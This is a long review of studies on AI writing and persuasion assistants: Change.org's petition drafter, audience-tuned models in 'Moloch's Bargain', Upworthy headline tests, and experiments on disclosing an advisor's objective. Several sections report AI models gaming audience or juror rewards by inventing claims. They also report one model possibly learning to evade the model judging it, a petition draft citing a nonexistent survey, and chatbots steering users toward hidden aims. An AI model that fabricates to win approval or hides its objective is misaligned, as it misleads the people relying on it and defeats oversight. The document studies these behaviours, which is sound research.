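None of these studies tested whether training an assistant to attract an audience makes different people's work more alike. Padmakumar and He came closest, because their writers used two differently trained models, in a random order. But one of the models, InstructGPT, was given extra training to produce responses that people rated highly, which is different from attracting an audience. Inoshita and colleagues found large differences in the spread of scores when they changed what they asked the model to do, but their study had no human writers. The RELATE experiment at Baidu varied the reward, but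 it compared ads written by one model rather than the work of different people.

To test directly whether an assistant's objective makes writers' work more alike, researchers could train one copy of a language model to raise clicks and another copy to raise something else, such as how well readers understood the text, then assign writers to them at random. If work became more alike in the click group than in the other, the objective would be responsible, since writers in both groups would be sharing an assistant with the rest of their group. The researchers would need to compare texts of similar length, because an assistant trained on clicks might also make everyone write shorter texts.

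## What happened when a petition site gave everyone an AI writer?

Experiments on writing assistants rarely give the writer a real audience. On Change.org, the largest petition website, visitors can sign a petition and then leave a comment. In 2023, the site introduced an AI tool that turns a short description of a cause into a full draft. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) measured the tool's effect on the text of petitions and the support they attracted, using 1.5 million petitions collected from 2022 to 2024.

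During the weeks that Corpus and colleagues compared, everyone who used the tool got the same OpenAI model with the same hidden instructions. Change.org's home page later described its AI as "trained to help your petition resonate with signers and decision makers", but the researchers don't report whether the company trained it on signature counts. The study is therefore evidence about a shared assistant on a site where signature counts matter, which is closer to metric-driven advice than the story and essay experiments were.

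### Comparing countries before and after

A before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because a lot else changed in 2023. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and anyone could paste its text into a petition. Corpus and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group that received something and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that didn't.

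The site fully launched the tool in the United States, Britain and Canada at the start of October 2023. Australians could not use it until late December, eleven weeks later, because of internal logistics at the company.

Suppose the median petition grew from 110 to 170 words in the countries with the tool, and from 105 to 111 words in Australia. The before-and-after change is 60 words, but Australia's 6 extra words suggest that petitions were getting longer anyway, so the estimated effect of the tool is 54. The full calculation uses every country and week:

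Y(c, t) = α(c) + λ(t) + β · Treated(c, t) + ε(c, t)

Y is the outcome, such as median length, in country c and week t. The term α(c) accounts for lasting differences between countries, and λ(t) accounts for anything that affects all countries in a given week. Treated is 1 where people had access to the tool and 0 elsewhere, so β is the estimated effect of access. The term ε is the variation the other terms don't explain.

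This comparison is valid only if the countries would have followed parallel trends without the tool. That can't be observed directly, but their trends did not detectably differ in the 65 weeks before the tool. When Corpus and colleagues ran the analysis with a false launch date in October 2022, they found no effect, as expected. They left out April to September 2023, when the site was testing versions of the tool on an unknown share of users.

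The main weakness is that the comparison relies on one country, Australia. Anything unusual there during those weeks, such as the national referendum on October 14, could be mistaken for an effect of the tool in the other countries. A second analysis compared each of the other countries with a weighted mix of Australia, New Zealand and India and found similar results.

### Longer, more formal and more alike

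Access to the tool raised the median length of petitions by 54 words, from 110, and their reading level by about 1.5 school grades, from grade 8. The Flesch-Kincaid formula calculates reading level from words per sentence and syllables per word, so a rise of 1.5 grades takes nearly four extra words in the average sentence or about one extra syllable in every eight words. Vocabulary within petitions also became more varied, rising from about 40 different words per 50-word run to between 42 and 43.

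Before the tool, the most common verbs in petition titles were short ones such as "stop" and "let". Afterwards, "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent, and the share of titles containing "implement" rose from under 1% to 4–5%. The jump came in October 2023 in the first three countries and around December in Australia, when Australians got the tool. Petitions also became much shorter for a while in mid-2024, when Change.org briefly switched to a different language model. The timing of these changes suggests that they came from the assistant, because there is no reason to think signers' tastes changed on the same dates.

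To measure similarity, Corpus and colleagues computed an embedding for each petition and compared every pair from the same country and week. Average similarity rose by 0.056, from 0.240. Each petition's vocabulary became more varied, but petitions could still become more alike because their writers were drawing on the same larger set of words.

The new petitions also read better. Fourteen graduate students rated 417 petitions from before and after the launch on five-point scales. Average scores rose from 2.73 to 3.43 for writing quality and from 2.46 to 3.12 for persuasiveness. This part of the study had no Australian comparison, so some of the rise may have other causes, such as people using ChatGPT. The students didn't know the communities the petitions came from, so they could judge whether an argument was clear and believable but not whether it would persuade the people it was meant for.

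### No gain in support

Petitions vary so much in ambition that their signature totals are hard to compare. A petition for a road crossing may need only a few dozen signatures, while one about a war may attract hundreds of thousands. Corpus and colleagues therefore used two low thresholds that almost any serious petition would need to pass. The first was one comment within 30 days, which they had registered in advance as their main outcome, and the second was ten signatures. Before the site introduced the tool, 35% of petitions passed the comment threshold and 39% passed the signature threshold.

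The estimated effect of access was a drop of 2.5 percentage points in the share with a comment (95% confidence interval: −6.4 to +1.3). The tool may have had no effect or done some harm, but it is unlikely to have raised the share by more than about one point.

The result for signatures was worse. In an earlier version of the study, the share of petitions reaching ten signatures fell by 5.2 percentage points, and the current version also finds a significant fall in its main analysis. The fall is no longer significant when the standard errors allow for petitions from the same country sharing the same circumstances, although that check is unreliable with only four countries. At other signature thresholds, the share either did not change or fell. The evidence that the AI writer didn't increase signatures is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reduced them.

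One possible explanation is that the tool attracted people who were less able to write or promote a petition. The number of people writing petitions did not change detectably, so a large influx is unlikely, but the mix of people writing them could still have changed.

Signatures and comments are proxies, since most people start a petition to change something. The study can't measure well whether petitions achieved that change, because petition authors declared victory on only 1.38% of the petitions collected, and some of those had no signatures.

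### Why the old signs of success stopped working

Corpus and colleagues studied length, reading level and variety of vocabulary because all three had predicted a petition's success before the tool was introduced. Access to the tool raised all three, but petitions were no more successful.

The link between these features and success also weakened. Before the tool, longer petitions were more likely to get a comment. Afterwards, extra words stopped helping once a petition reached the tool's usual length, roughly 100 to 250 words. This comparison used about 250,000 petitions from each period.

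The students' ratings show a similar change, though they cover far fewer petitions. The table gives the factor by which the odds of success changed for each extra point on a rating scale. A factor of 1 means no relationship. A factor of 2.41 would raise a 25% chance of getting a comment to about 44%.

| Rating | Measure of success | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | A comment within 30 days | 2.41 | 1.19 |
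| Persuasiveness | Ten signatures | 2.83 | 1.49 |
| Writing quality | A comment within 30 days | 1.52 | 0.88 |
| Writing quality | Ten signatures | 1.86 | 1.22 |

All four factors fell, but only the two falls for persuasiveness were statistically significant. The relationship reversed only between writing quality and comments, where the factor of 0.88 is too close to 1 to distinguish from no relationship in a sample this small. The ratings predicted success less well than before, but there is little evidence that good writing began to put people off.

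Once anyone could use an AI writer, a petition's length became a much weaker sign of its author's commitment. In 2022, someone who wrote 200 well-organized words had probably thought about the cause and spent some time on it, and may also have been more willing to send the link to everyone they knew. By late 2023, anyone could get 200 well-organized words by typing a sentence. Goodhart's law usually involves people aiming at a measure, but here the tool added length by default, so the proxy weakened without anyone needing to aim at it.

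An advisor trained on petitions from 2022 would have learned to recommend longer and more polished text, because those features predicted success at the time. A year later, that advice would have been of little use overall. It might still have been useful to people who wrote their own petitions. The analysis after the launch combines hand-written and AI-written petitions, so length and polish could have kept predicting success among the hand-written ones while the overall relationship weakened.

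### Three explanations

Corpus and colleagues offer three reasons why better-written petitions did not attract more support. They didn't test any of them directly.

The tool may have improved the prose without improving the substance. A language model given only one sentence about a dangerous junction can't add the name of the child who was hurt there. Before-and-after comparisons of the launch show that titles became slightly less concrete, with the median score on a concreteness scale falling from 3.63 to 3.50, and that the share of petitions naming a decision-maker fell from 21% to 11%. The second drop could also mean that petitions became less specific, or it could just reflect a change in the site's form.

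When an author gives the tool too little information, it may also make something up. The Transparency Project, a British charity concerned with the family courts, heard from a woman whose Change.org draft cited a survey by the charity in which 70% of parents disputed a court officer's report of their interview. The charity had never run such a survey. The woman checked before publishing. This is only one case, but it shows how a draft can look well supported without containing real evidence.

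Another possibility is that readers suspected AI and trusted the petitions less. Other studies have found that people judge writers more harshly when they suspect them of using AI. But during the eleven weeks, Change.org didn't tell readers that a petition might be AI-written, and its home page didn't mention the tool. Readers would have had to recognize AI writing by its style, and they had less practice at this in late 2023 than they do now. If suspicion matters, the problem may have grown since. By early 2026, some visitors to the home page could start a petition only through the AI tool, and *Change.org Overview*, a company page updated in August 2026, presents AI-assisted drafting in two minutes as the way to begin.

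The third explanation is that authors cared less about petitions they had barely written. Research on other writing tools has found that people don't feel they own a text when AI did most of the work. Earlier studies of petition sites suggest that most signatures come through social media, news coverage and direct requests to friends, so an author who loses interest after publishing will collect few. This explanation fits the results well, but Corpus and colleagues had no data on how often authors shared their petitions. They suggest requiring more input from authors, which would help if the explanation is right.

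All three explanations assume that better text should have brought in more support, but better text may never have had much effect. If committed authors both wrote longer petitions and promoted them harder, length would have predicted success in 2022 even if no reader cared about it. A tool that added only length would then have had no effect on support. This is enough to explain a flat result, but a fall in support would need another cause, such as suspicious readers or authors who made less effort.

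Competition between petitions could also produce a flat result. If people sign a limited number of petitions a month, a better text may win one author signatures that would otherwise have gone to another. The study wouldn't detect this because it compares whole countries. The effect is probably modest, though, if most people sign because a friend asked them to.

### Did returning authors do worse with the tool?

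Corpus and colleagues also looked at 4,611 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who posted a second petition at least six months after their first. Following the same people should show whether the results came from a change in who was writing. The table compares each group's second petitions with its first. Odds below 1 mean second petitions were less likely to get a comment within 30 days.

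| Access to the tool | Change in length | Odds of a comment, second petition relative to first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| For neither petition | +6% | 0.83 | 0.65 to 1.05 |
| For the second only | +39% | 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.88 |
| For both petitions | +7% | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.89 |

The result for length is convincing, because second petitions became much longer only when the author had gained access in between.

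The result for comments is weaker than Corpus and colleagues suggest. They point out that authors who gained access to the tool did significantly worse on their second petition, while authors who never had it showed no significant drop. But second petitions did worse in every group, and the largest drop was among authors who had the tool both times. Also, finding a significant drop in one group but not in another doesn't show that the two drops differ.

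The study's appendix directly compares returning authors who gained access to the tool with those who never had it. The decline was 0.090 larger on the logarithmic scale among those who gained access, with a standard error of 0.121. Gaining access was thus associated with about 9% lower odds, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 28% lower to 16% higher. These data are consistent with the main finding that the tool didn't help, but they don't show that it hurt.

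Among the 2,697 authors whose first petition got no comment within 30 days, those with access to the tool also did no better on their second petition than those without it. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, by contrast, the least creative writers gained the most from AI ideas. The raters in that experiment were strangers paid to read every story they were given, whereas a petition has to attract readers.

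### How much of the similarity is length?

Part of the rise in similarity may come from length, a problem Liu and Shu identified in embedding scores. The petitions became about half again as long while their similarity rose by 23%. Subtracting the change in Australia would not remove this effect, because petitions there didn't lengthen in the same way.

The appendix has many checks, but none compares petitions of similar length. Corpus and colleagues tried a shorter period before the launch, included very short petitions and adjusted for things such as the share of new users. None of these checks removes the effect of length, and the study doesn't report how sensitive its OpenAI embedding model is to length.

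Access to the tool did not significantly increase the length of petitions about government and public safety, which were already longer than average. If those petitions also became more alike, greater length is unlikely to be the reason. The study reports their wording and outcomes but not their similarity.

Petitions probably still became somewhat more alike. The mix of subjects barely changed, so this wasn't just because people were writing about the same things. The spread of "implement" through titles is also evidence that doesn't depend on embeddings, although one verb can't show much about the size of the overall change. The direction of the similarity result is plausible, but 0.056 isn't a reliable measure of how much the assistant alone made petitions converge.

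### Access and use

The main analysis measures the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not an author used it. This was sensible because people who accept an AI draft may care less about their cause than people who write their own. Comparing those two groups directly would confuse the effect of the tool with differences between the people in them.

The study's estimates blend users of the AI writer with non-users. Corpus and colleagues built a classifier to recognize the tool's drafts. In the last of the eleven weeks, it labeled 67.9% of petitions in the countries with access as AI-generated, and 27.7% in Australia. Some of the flagged Australian petitions probably came from ChatGPT, and some were false positives, since the classifier also flagged 8.8% of petitions from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The study therefore compares heavier use of AI writing with lighter use,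 a difference of about 40 percentage points.

If access affected support only through those extra AI-written petitions, the effect on each of them would be about two and a half times the overall estimate. The 2.5-point fall in the share of petitions with a comment would become a fall of about 6 points, with an interval from a fall of 16 to a rise of 3. So a modest benefit to the people who used the tool is harder to rule out than the headline result suggests. The assumption may be wrong, because access could also have changed how readers treated hand-written petitions.

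*Prompting Democracy*, a registered field experiment on an Italian political platform that launched in April 2026, may provide a more direct comparison. Users develop policy proposals alone or with an AI assistant, and other users then discuss and vote on them. The researchers plan to compare the quality and reception of the two kinds of proposal. The Italian assistant develops each proposal through a conversation with its author, so it may draw out local details that Change.org's tool never had.

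## Does tuning text to an audience make it less truthful?

A language model can invent facts without training on audience figures, as the Change.org draft with the nonexistent survey suggests. Training on audience reactions could make this worse. If a model's reward depends only on whether people choose its text, an invented detail that people like raises the reward as much as a true one.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou told the models to be persuasive but stay true to the source (the product description, the candidate's biography or the article).

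### Training on a simulated audience

For each source, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 characters, each of whom commented on both versions and picked one. The paper's two examples are film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou trained the models on these choices in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the version that most characters picked, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and trains the model to write more like that. Text feedback also trains the model to predict the characters' comments, in the hope that it will learn why one version won. Training with text feedback minimizes the average of

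−log π(w | s) − λ · Σ log π(cᵢ | s, v₁, v₂)

Here s is the source, v₁ and v₂ are the two versions, w is the winner, cᵢ is the comment from character i, and π is the probability the model gives to a text. The weight λ was 1. The first part shrinks as the model becomes more likely to write the winning version, and the second shrinks as the model gets better at predicting comments. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first part. Neither part depends on whether the winning version is true.

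Pitches for a Garmin watch case show how tuning can introduce an unsupported claim. The original model's pitch didn't specify the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, it described a "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description didn't mention silicone.

El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new sources for each task and used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to check the texts. In the table, "flagged" is the share of texts in which GPT-4o found a problem. For sales pitches, the problem was misrepresentation. For campaign statements and news posts, it was any number that didn't appear in the source, which El and Zou call disinformation. "Won" is the share of choices in which the simulated audience preferred the trained model's text to the original model's, so 50% is a tie.

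| Text and model | Flagged before training | Flagged after rejection fine-tuning | Won | Flagged after text feedback | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 50.1% | 1.3% | 50.5% |
| Sales pitches, Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 56.3% | 2.6% | 55.9% |
| Campaign statements, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 52.4% | 7.2% | 53.0% |
| Campaign statements, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 54.2% | 6.4% | 54.9% |
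| News posts, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 55.4% | 4.8% | 57.5% |
| News posts, Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 52.8% | 5.5% | 52.4% |

After training, Qwen and Llama both used more numbers in campaign statements. The share of statements containing populist phrases also rose, from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23.0% to between 24% and 25% for Llama. In news posts, one model used more numbers and the other used fewer, although both became more popular with the simulated audience. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading but almost no more appealing.

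The paper's abstract is a poor guide to these results because it pairs a sales gain from one training method with a harm from the other, and an election gain by Llama with harms by Qwen. The abstract of El and Zou's paper on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, has the same mismatches.

### How solid are the increases?

GPT-4o judged the texts three times, and its verdicts varied. The average share of Llama's sales pitches that it flagged rose from 2.28% to 2.60% after training with text feedback, a relative increase of 14%. But in two of the three rounds, the share was 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other round.

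El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation and populist language increased for both models with both methods. But the rate of added numbers did not change on average in campaign statements, and in news posts it increased only for Qwen with text feedback, from 2.7% to 4.8%.

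The original models' rates differed between the two experiments, although they should have been about the same because no audience had influenced the models yet. Populist phrases appeared in 26.7% of the original Qwen's statements in one experiment and 22.0% in the other, a bigger gap than training produced in the first. The original Llama added numbers to 7.8% of its news posts in one and 5.9% in the other, a gap nearly as large as the fall after training. Different samples of candidates and articles, or chance variation in what the models wrote, could explain these gaps. The best-supported result on added numbers is that Qwen added them to a larger share of its news posts after text feedback, which happened with both audiences.

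Counting added numbers is also a rough test of truth, because it treats a correct figure from outside the source article as disinformation and misses invented quotations. In one of the paper's examples, a post gave 80 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, where the article reported at least 78.

El and Zou checked only the sales results with people. They asked 38 participants to compare Llama's pitches for 49 products from before and after training with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. However, they were not spending their own money, and they saw the two pitches without the original product description, so they had little chance of noticing invented claims. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to penalize false claims.

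Misrepresentation can't explain most of the trained model's appeal. GPT-4o flagged misrepresentation in only 2.6% of Llama's pitches after text feedback. Even if every flagged pitch had won every comparison, those pitches would account for only 1.3 of the 5.9 points by which the model's win rate exceeded 50%. The rest came from pitches that GPT-4o didn't flag, which suggests that an honest version of the model could have kept most of the gain.

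### What real readers click on

The Upworthy Research Archive contains 32,487 A/B tests of headlines and images that the news site Upworthy ran on its audience between January 2013 and April 2015.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, counted emotional words in 53,699 headlines from 12,448 of these tests. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so at the average click-through rate of 1.39%, one more negative word would add roughly three clicks per 10,000 views. Words associated with sadness raised the click-through rate, words associated with joy or fear lowered it, and words associated with anger had no clear effect.

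Robertson and colleagues describe the effect as causal, but Upworthy randomized whole headlines, not individual words. An editor who wrote a sadder headline may also have made it more specific or more mysterious, so the tests show which headline won, but why it won is less certain.

In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) compared 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive. They also found that negative words were associated with more clicks, but found no significant effect of positive words. Their model, which used features such as length, pronouns and emotional words, picked the more successful headline only 54% of the time, so a rule such as "use negative words" is of little help with any single headline.

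Both studies came out before the archive's maintainers reported a serious fault. From June 25, 2013 to January 10, 2014, a caching error made the site show one version at a time instead of choosing at random for each visitor. *TEA-Time* (2026) reports that this affected roughly 22% of the tests in the archive. In those tests, a headline might have won because of when it ran. The fault probably added noise more than it favored negative words, but the exact figures need rechecking without those months. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* uses evidence from outside the archive and reports a similar preference in what people share.

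A negative headline can be accurate, and a story about a famine probably should have one. The risk comes from an advisor that recommends negative words whatever the story is about. Headlines that say less can also get more clicks. In one Upworthy test, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click-through rate of 1.20%, while a headline that named Batman had 0.27%. Leaving out the name doesn't make the headline false, but it tells the reader less. Serra-Garcia's freelance writers likewise included less information about the research when they were paid for attention. The Upworthy studies didn't check headlines against their articles, so they can't show whether less accurate headlines tend to get more clicks.

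The Batman example comes from *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026), which used the archive to test simulated readers. Jung and An left out the faulty months and took 2,892 pairs of headlines with a clear winner. The base version of Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click, chose the real winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. After training on earlier Upworthy clicks, the same model reached 86.5%. Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model from Anthropic, reached 72.1% without that training.

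The untrained Qwen model also preferred headlines with question marks, which real readers clicked less. An advisor trained on that model's preferences would learn to use more question marks and so lose clicks. El and Zou's campaign statements and news posts should be treated with caution for this reason, since they weren't tested on people. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by training AdLlama on real clicks.

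### What it costs to stay truthful

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) measured how much persuasiveness a model loses when training penalizes dishonest tactics. They had language models play the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easier to identify. Another model played a juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in that probability.

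A skeptical juror started at 10%. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised that figure by an average of 49 percentage points, and an 8-billion one raised it by 37. After training, both raised it by 86. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Both models also invented more claims when they tried to sell a house or gave nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't been trained on.

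Some of the inventions may have been mistakes, because the models became worse at recognizing unsupported claims during training. When Wei and colleagues also trained the models to recognize such claims, they did so almost perfectly but still used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the models returned to those tactics during training, even when the rules appeared in their written reasoning.

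Changing the reward worked better. The new reward was, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting,

final probability − initial probability − 0.3 × (number of kinds of forbidden tactic used)

With the penalty, a forbidden tactic was worth using only if it raised the probability of conviction by more than 30 percentage points. This cut the average number of such tactics by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. Persuasiveness still improved during training, but only by 27% and 26%, compared with about 76% and 132% without the penalty and with a simpler prompt. The larger model did better when it first learned from honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. Its use of forbidden tactics then fell by 60%, and its persuasiveness rose by 48%.

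These percentages overstate the improvement in honesty. Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, such as pressing the juror to change their mind, while false and misleading claims were harder to remove. The penalty applies only once to each kind of tactic, so after one invented claim, five more add no further penalty. The same model played the juror, judged which tactics the prosecutor had used, and set the penalties, so the prosecutor may partly have learned to avoid detection.

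Measures to keep text accurate have lowered predicted performance by very different amounts in commercial systems. The rewards for correctness and diversity in Wang and colleagues' RELATE system sharply lowered predicted conversions, while the faithfulness check in INTERACTOR barely lowered predicted clicks.

How much persuasiveness an AI loses by sticking to the truth may depend on whether the truth supports its case. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. In a later experiment with new participants, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and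 truthful arguments. The rise shrank to 4.6 points, but the fall was 11.0, not significantly different from before. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so the instruction ruled out many of the arguments for the theories but few of those against them.

By the same reasoning, a rule against false claims should make a pitch only slightly less persuasive when the product is good, but much less persuasive when the pitch depends on exaggeration. This is an inference from conversations about conspiracies, as Costello and colleagues didn't study advertising or train a model to persuade.

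With the instruction, explicitly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% of those the model made when promoting a theory, but the model still persuaded some people, partly by selecting true facts and leaving out the context. A similar method would work in a sales pitch. Checking each claim against the product description would catch the invented silicone, but not a pitch that praised the case's colors without mentioning that it doesn't fit the customer's watch.

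## Should an advisor say what it is optimizing?

A creator who knows that a company trained its advisor to raise sales has a reason to check what the advice leaves out. Most people who want advisors to disclose their objectives have something like this in mind, but a company could disclose at least four different things, and could be open about one while keeping quiet about the rest:

- The metric, such as click-through rate, tells creators which results the advice might improve.
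- The training objective covers everything the developer rewarded or penalized, including details such as AdLlama's length penalty. It helps to explain odd habits in the advice.
- Who profits is a separate matter. A platform that charges advertisers per click earns money from clicks that never lead to a sale.
- The expected cost to other goals is what the creator may lose by following the advice. Wang and colleagues measured such a cost at Baidu when they found that rewarding conversions made ads less varied and less accurate.

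### Why a creator would want to know

Suppose an advisor tells an editor to leave a person's name out of a headline. If the developer trained it on clicks, the suggestion is some evidence that omitting the name attracts clicks, but no evidence about whether readers will understand the story. If the developer trained it on readers' comprehension, the same suggestion is some evidence that omitting the name helps them understand. The editor can't tell how much weight to give the suggestion without knowing which measure the developer used.

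An editor who knows what the advisor is optimizing can tell the likely direction of its error but not the size. If the metric is clicks, the editor still doesn't know whether the shorter headline will confuse one reader in a hundred or one in three. This is a good reason to ask for the expected harm as well as the metric.

An advisor may also optimize for someone other than the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes an experiment in which assistants steered some of the 1,035 participants, from the United States and Britain, toward aims that benefited the system's owner. Those aims included keeping people dependent on the assistant, collecting their data and influencing what they bought. Companies now have a direct financial reason to influence purchases. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), and the ads reportedly reached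 about $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks.

Creators can judge advice by its results, without knowing what the advisor is optimizing, when they can see the results they care about. But on most platforms they see the platform's own numbers, so an advisor that raises watch time while making everything else worse will look like a good advisor.

People also often don't notice a slant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an autocomplete assistant running on GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

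Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without the assistant's help and took only 11.5% entirely from its suggestions. Even so, people with the assistant favorable to social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

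Few participants noticed that the assistant favored one view. Only 10% of those who probably shared that view said the assistant's suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed with it. These groups are approximate because the researchers asked about earlier opinions only after the task, when the assistant had already influenced the answers a little.

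The assistant in this experiment took an extreme position on a question with two obvious sides. An advisor that favors suspense over clarity may be harder to detect, because its suggestions don't visibly leave out an opposing view.

### Warnings without a direction

If people don't notice a bias, pointing it out ought to help. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested this in the second of two later experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the first had 1,485 participants, who wrote about standardized testing. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its view on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a plain list had less effect.

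In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some received a warning about the bias before they wrote, and others learned about it immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in opinions. About three-quarters of participants with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

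This counts against disclosure, but how much depends on what the warning told people. Dolan describes it as a warning about the tool's bias, Science News compares it to the standard reminder that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Scientific American describes it as a warning about possible misinformation. None of these accounts suggests that participants learned which side the assistant favored. People who are told only that advice may be biased don't know which way to correct for it.

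### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

A later experiment compared a general notice with a specific one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Its developers instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. A third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card and a banner saying the chatbot was an AI. For the rest, the card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for, its actual instructions and the fact that it had been told not to reveal its purpose.

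Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 with the AI label. With the full card, it rose by 6.3, about half as much. The label probably didn't reduce the effect because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) went further and attached the explanation to individual replies. They had 488 people in the United States ask a chatbot for advice on an everyday topic. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money toward risky decisions. About half of the participants saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. Clicking the tag showed the manipulative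 phrase, how it might influence the reader and what hidden aim it served.

People moved 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was promoting without these explanations, and 3.3 points with them. This is a large effect, especially since the chatbot had already had three turns to influence everyone.

However, Smith and colleagues took the tags from the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. An outside group couldn't do this. When two of the researchers labeled 100 replies by reading them, they agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model given the same job hardly agreed with them. A platform that runs its own advisor at least knows the instructions it gave.

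Both results should be discounted somewhat. Participants who have just learned that a study involves manipulation may report less change because they don't want to look gullible. Those who were less persuaded also weren't necessarily better advised. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot relied on facts and evidence, so some people may have resisted arguments that should have convinced them.

A useful notice would help a creator reject the suggestions that conflict with their goal and keep the others. This matters more for creators than for the people in these experiments, because an advisor trained on watch time will often be right that an introduction drags. Neither experiment measured whether people could tell the two kinds of suggestion apart. Smith and colleagues found that people who saw the explanations rated the advice worse on every measure, including accuracy and helpfulness. That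 is the right response to a chatbot built to do harm, but it could be an overreaction to an advisor that gives both good and bad advice.

### Labels that show who profits

The usual way to disclose a financial interest is a "Sponsored" label. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested one with 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader unaffected by promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

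The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
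| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The label and warning lowered the share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. A modest benefit is still possible, because the standard errors imply a 95% interval from a fall of 12.5 points to a rise of about 1. The researchers collected data for the unlabeled condition in January and the labeled one in February, so the comparison is somewhat less reliable than one from a single randomized trial.

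Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with how the chatbot argued. The chatbot persuaded partly by making the books without sponsors less appealing, adding caveats or describing them flatly, which a label on the sponsored book doesn't reveal. A creative advisor could do the same by describing one title at length and giving the others half a line.

Together, these experiments suggest that people correct for influence better when they know what the system is meant to make them think or do. Learning only that it is an AI, that it may be biased or that someone has paid for a recommendation seems to help much less. The comparison is loose because the studies differ in subject, wording and what they measured. None involved people getting advice on their own creative work, and none tested a notice about a metric or expected costs.

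### Will anyone read it?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their card on the screen for at least ten seconds before participants could continue. Their experiment therefore measured the effect of a notice that people had to look at. They also warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to such cards. A video maker might see one with every suggestion.

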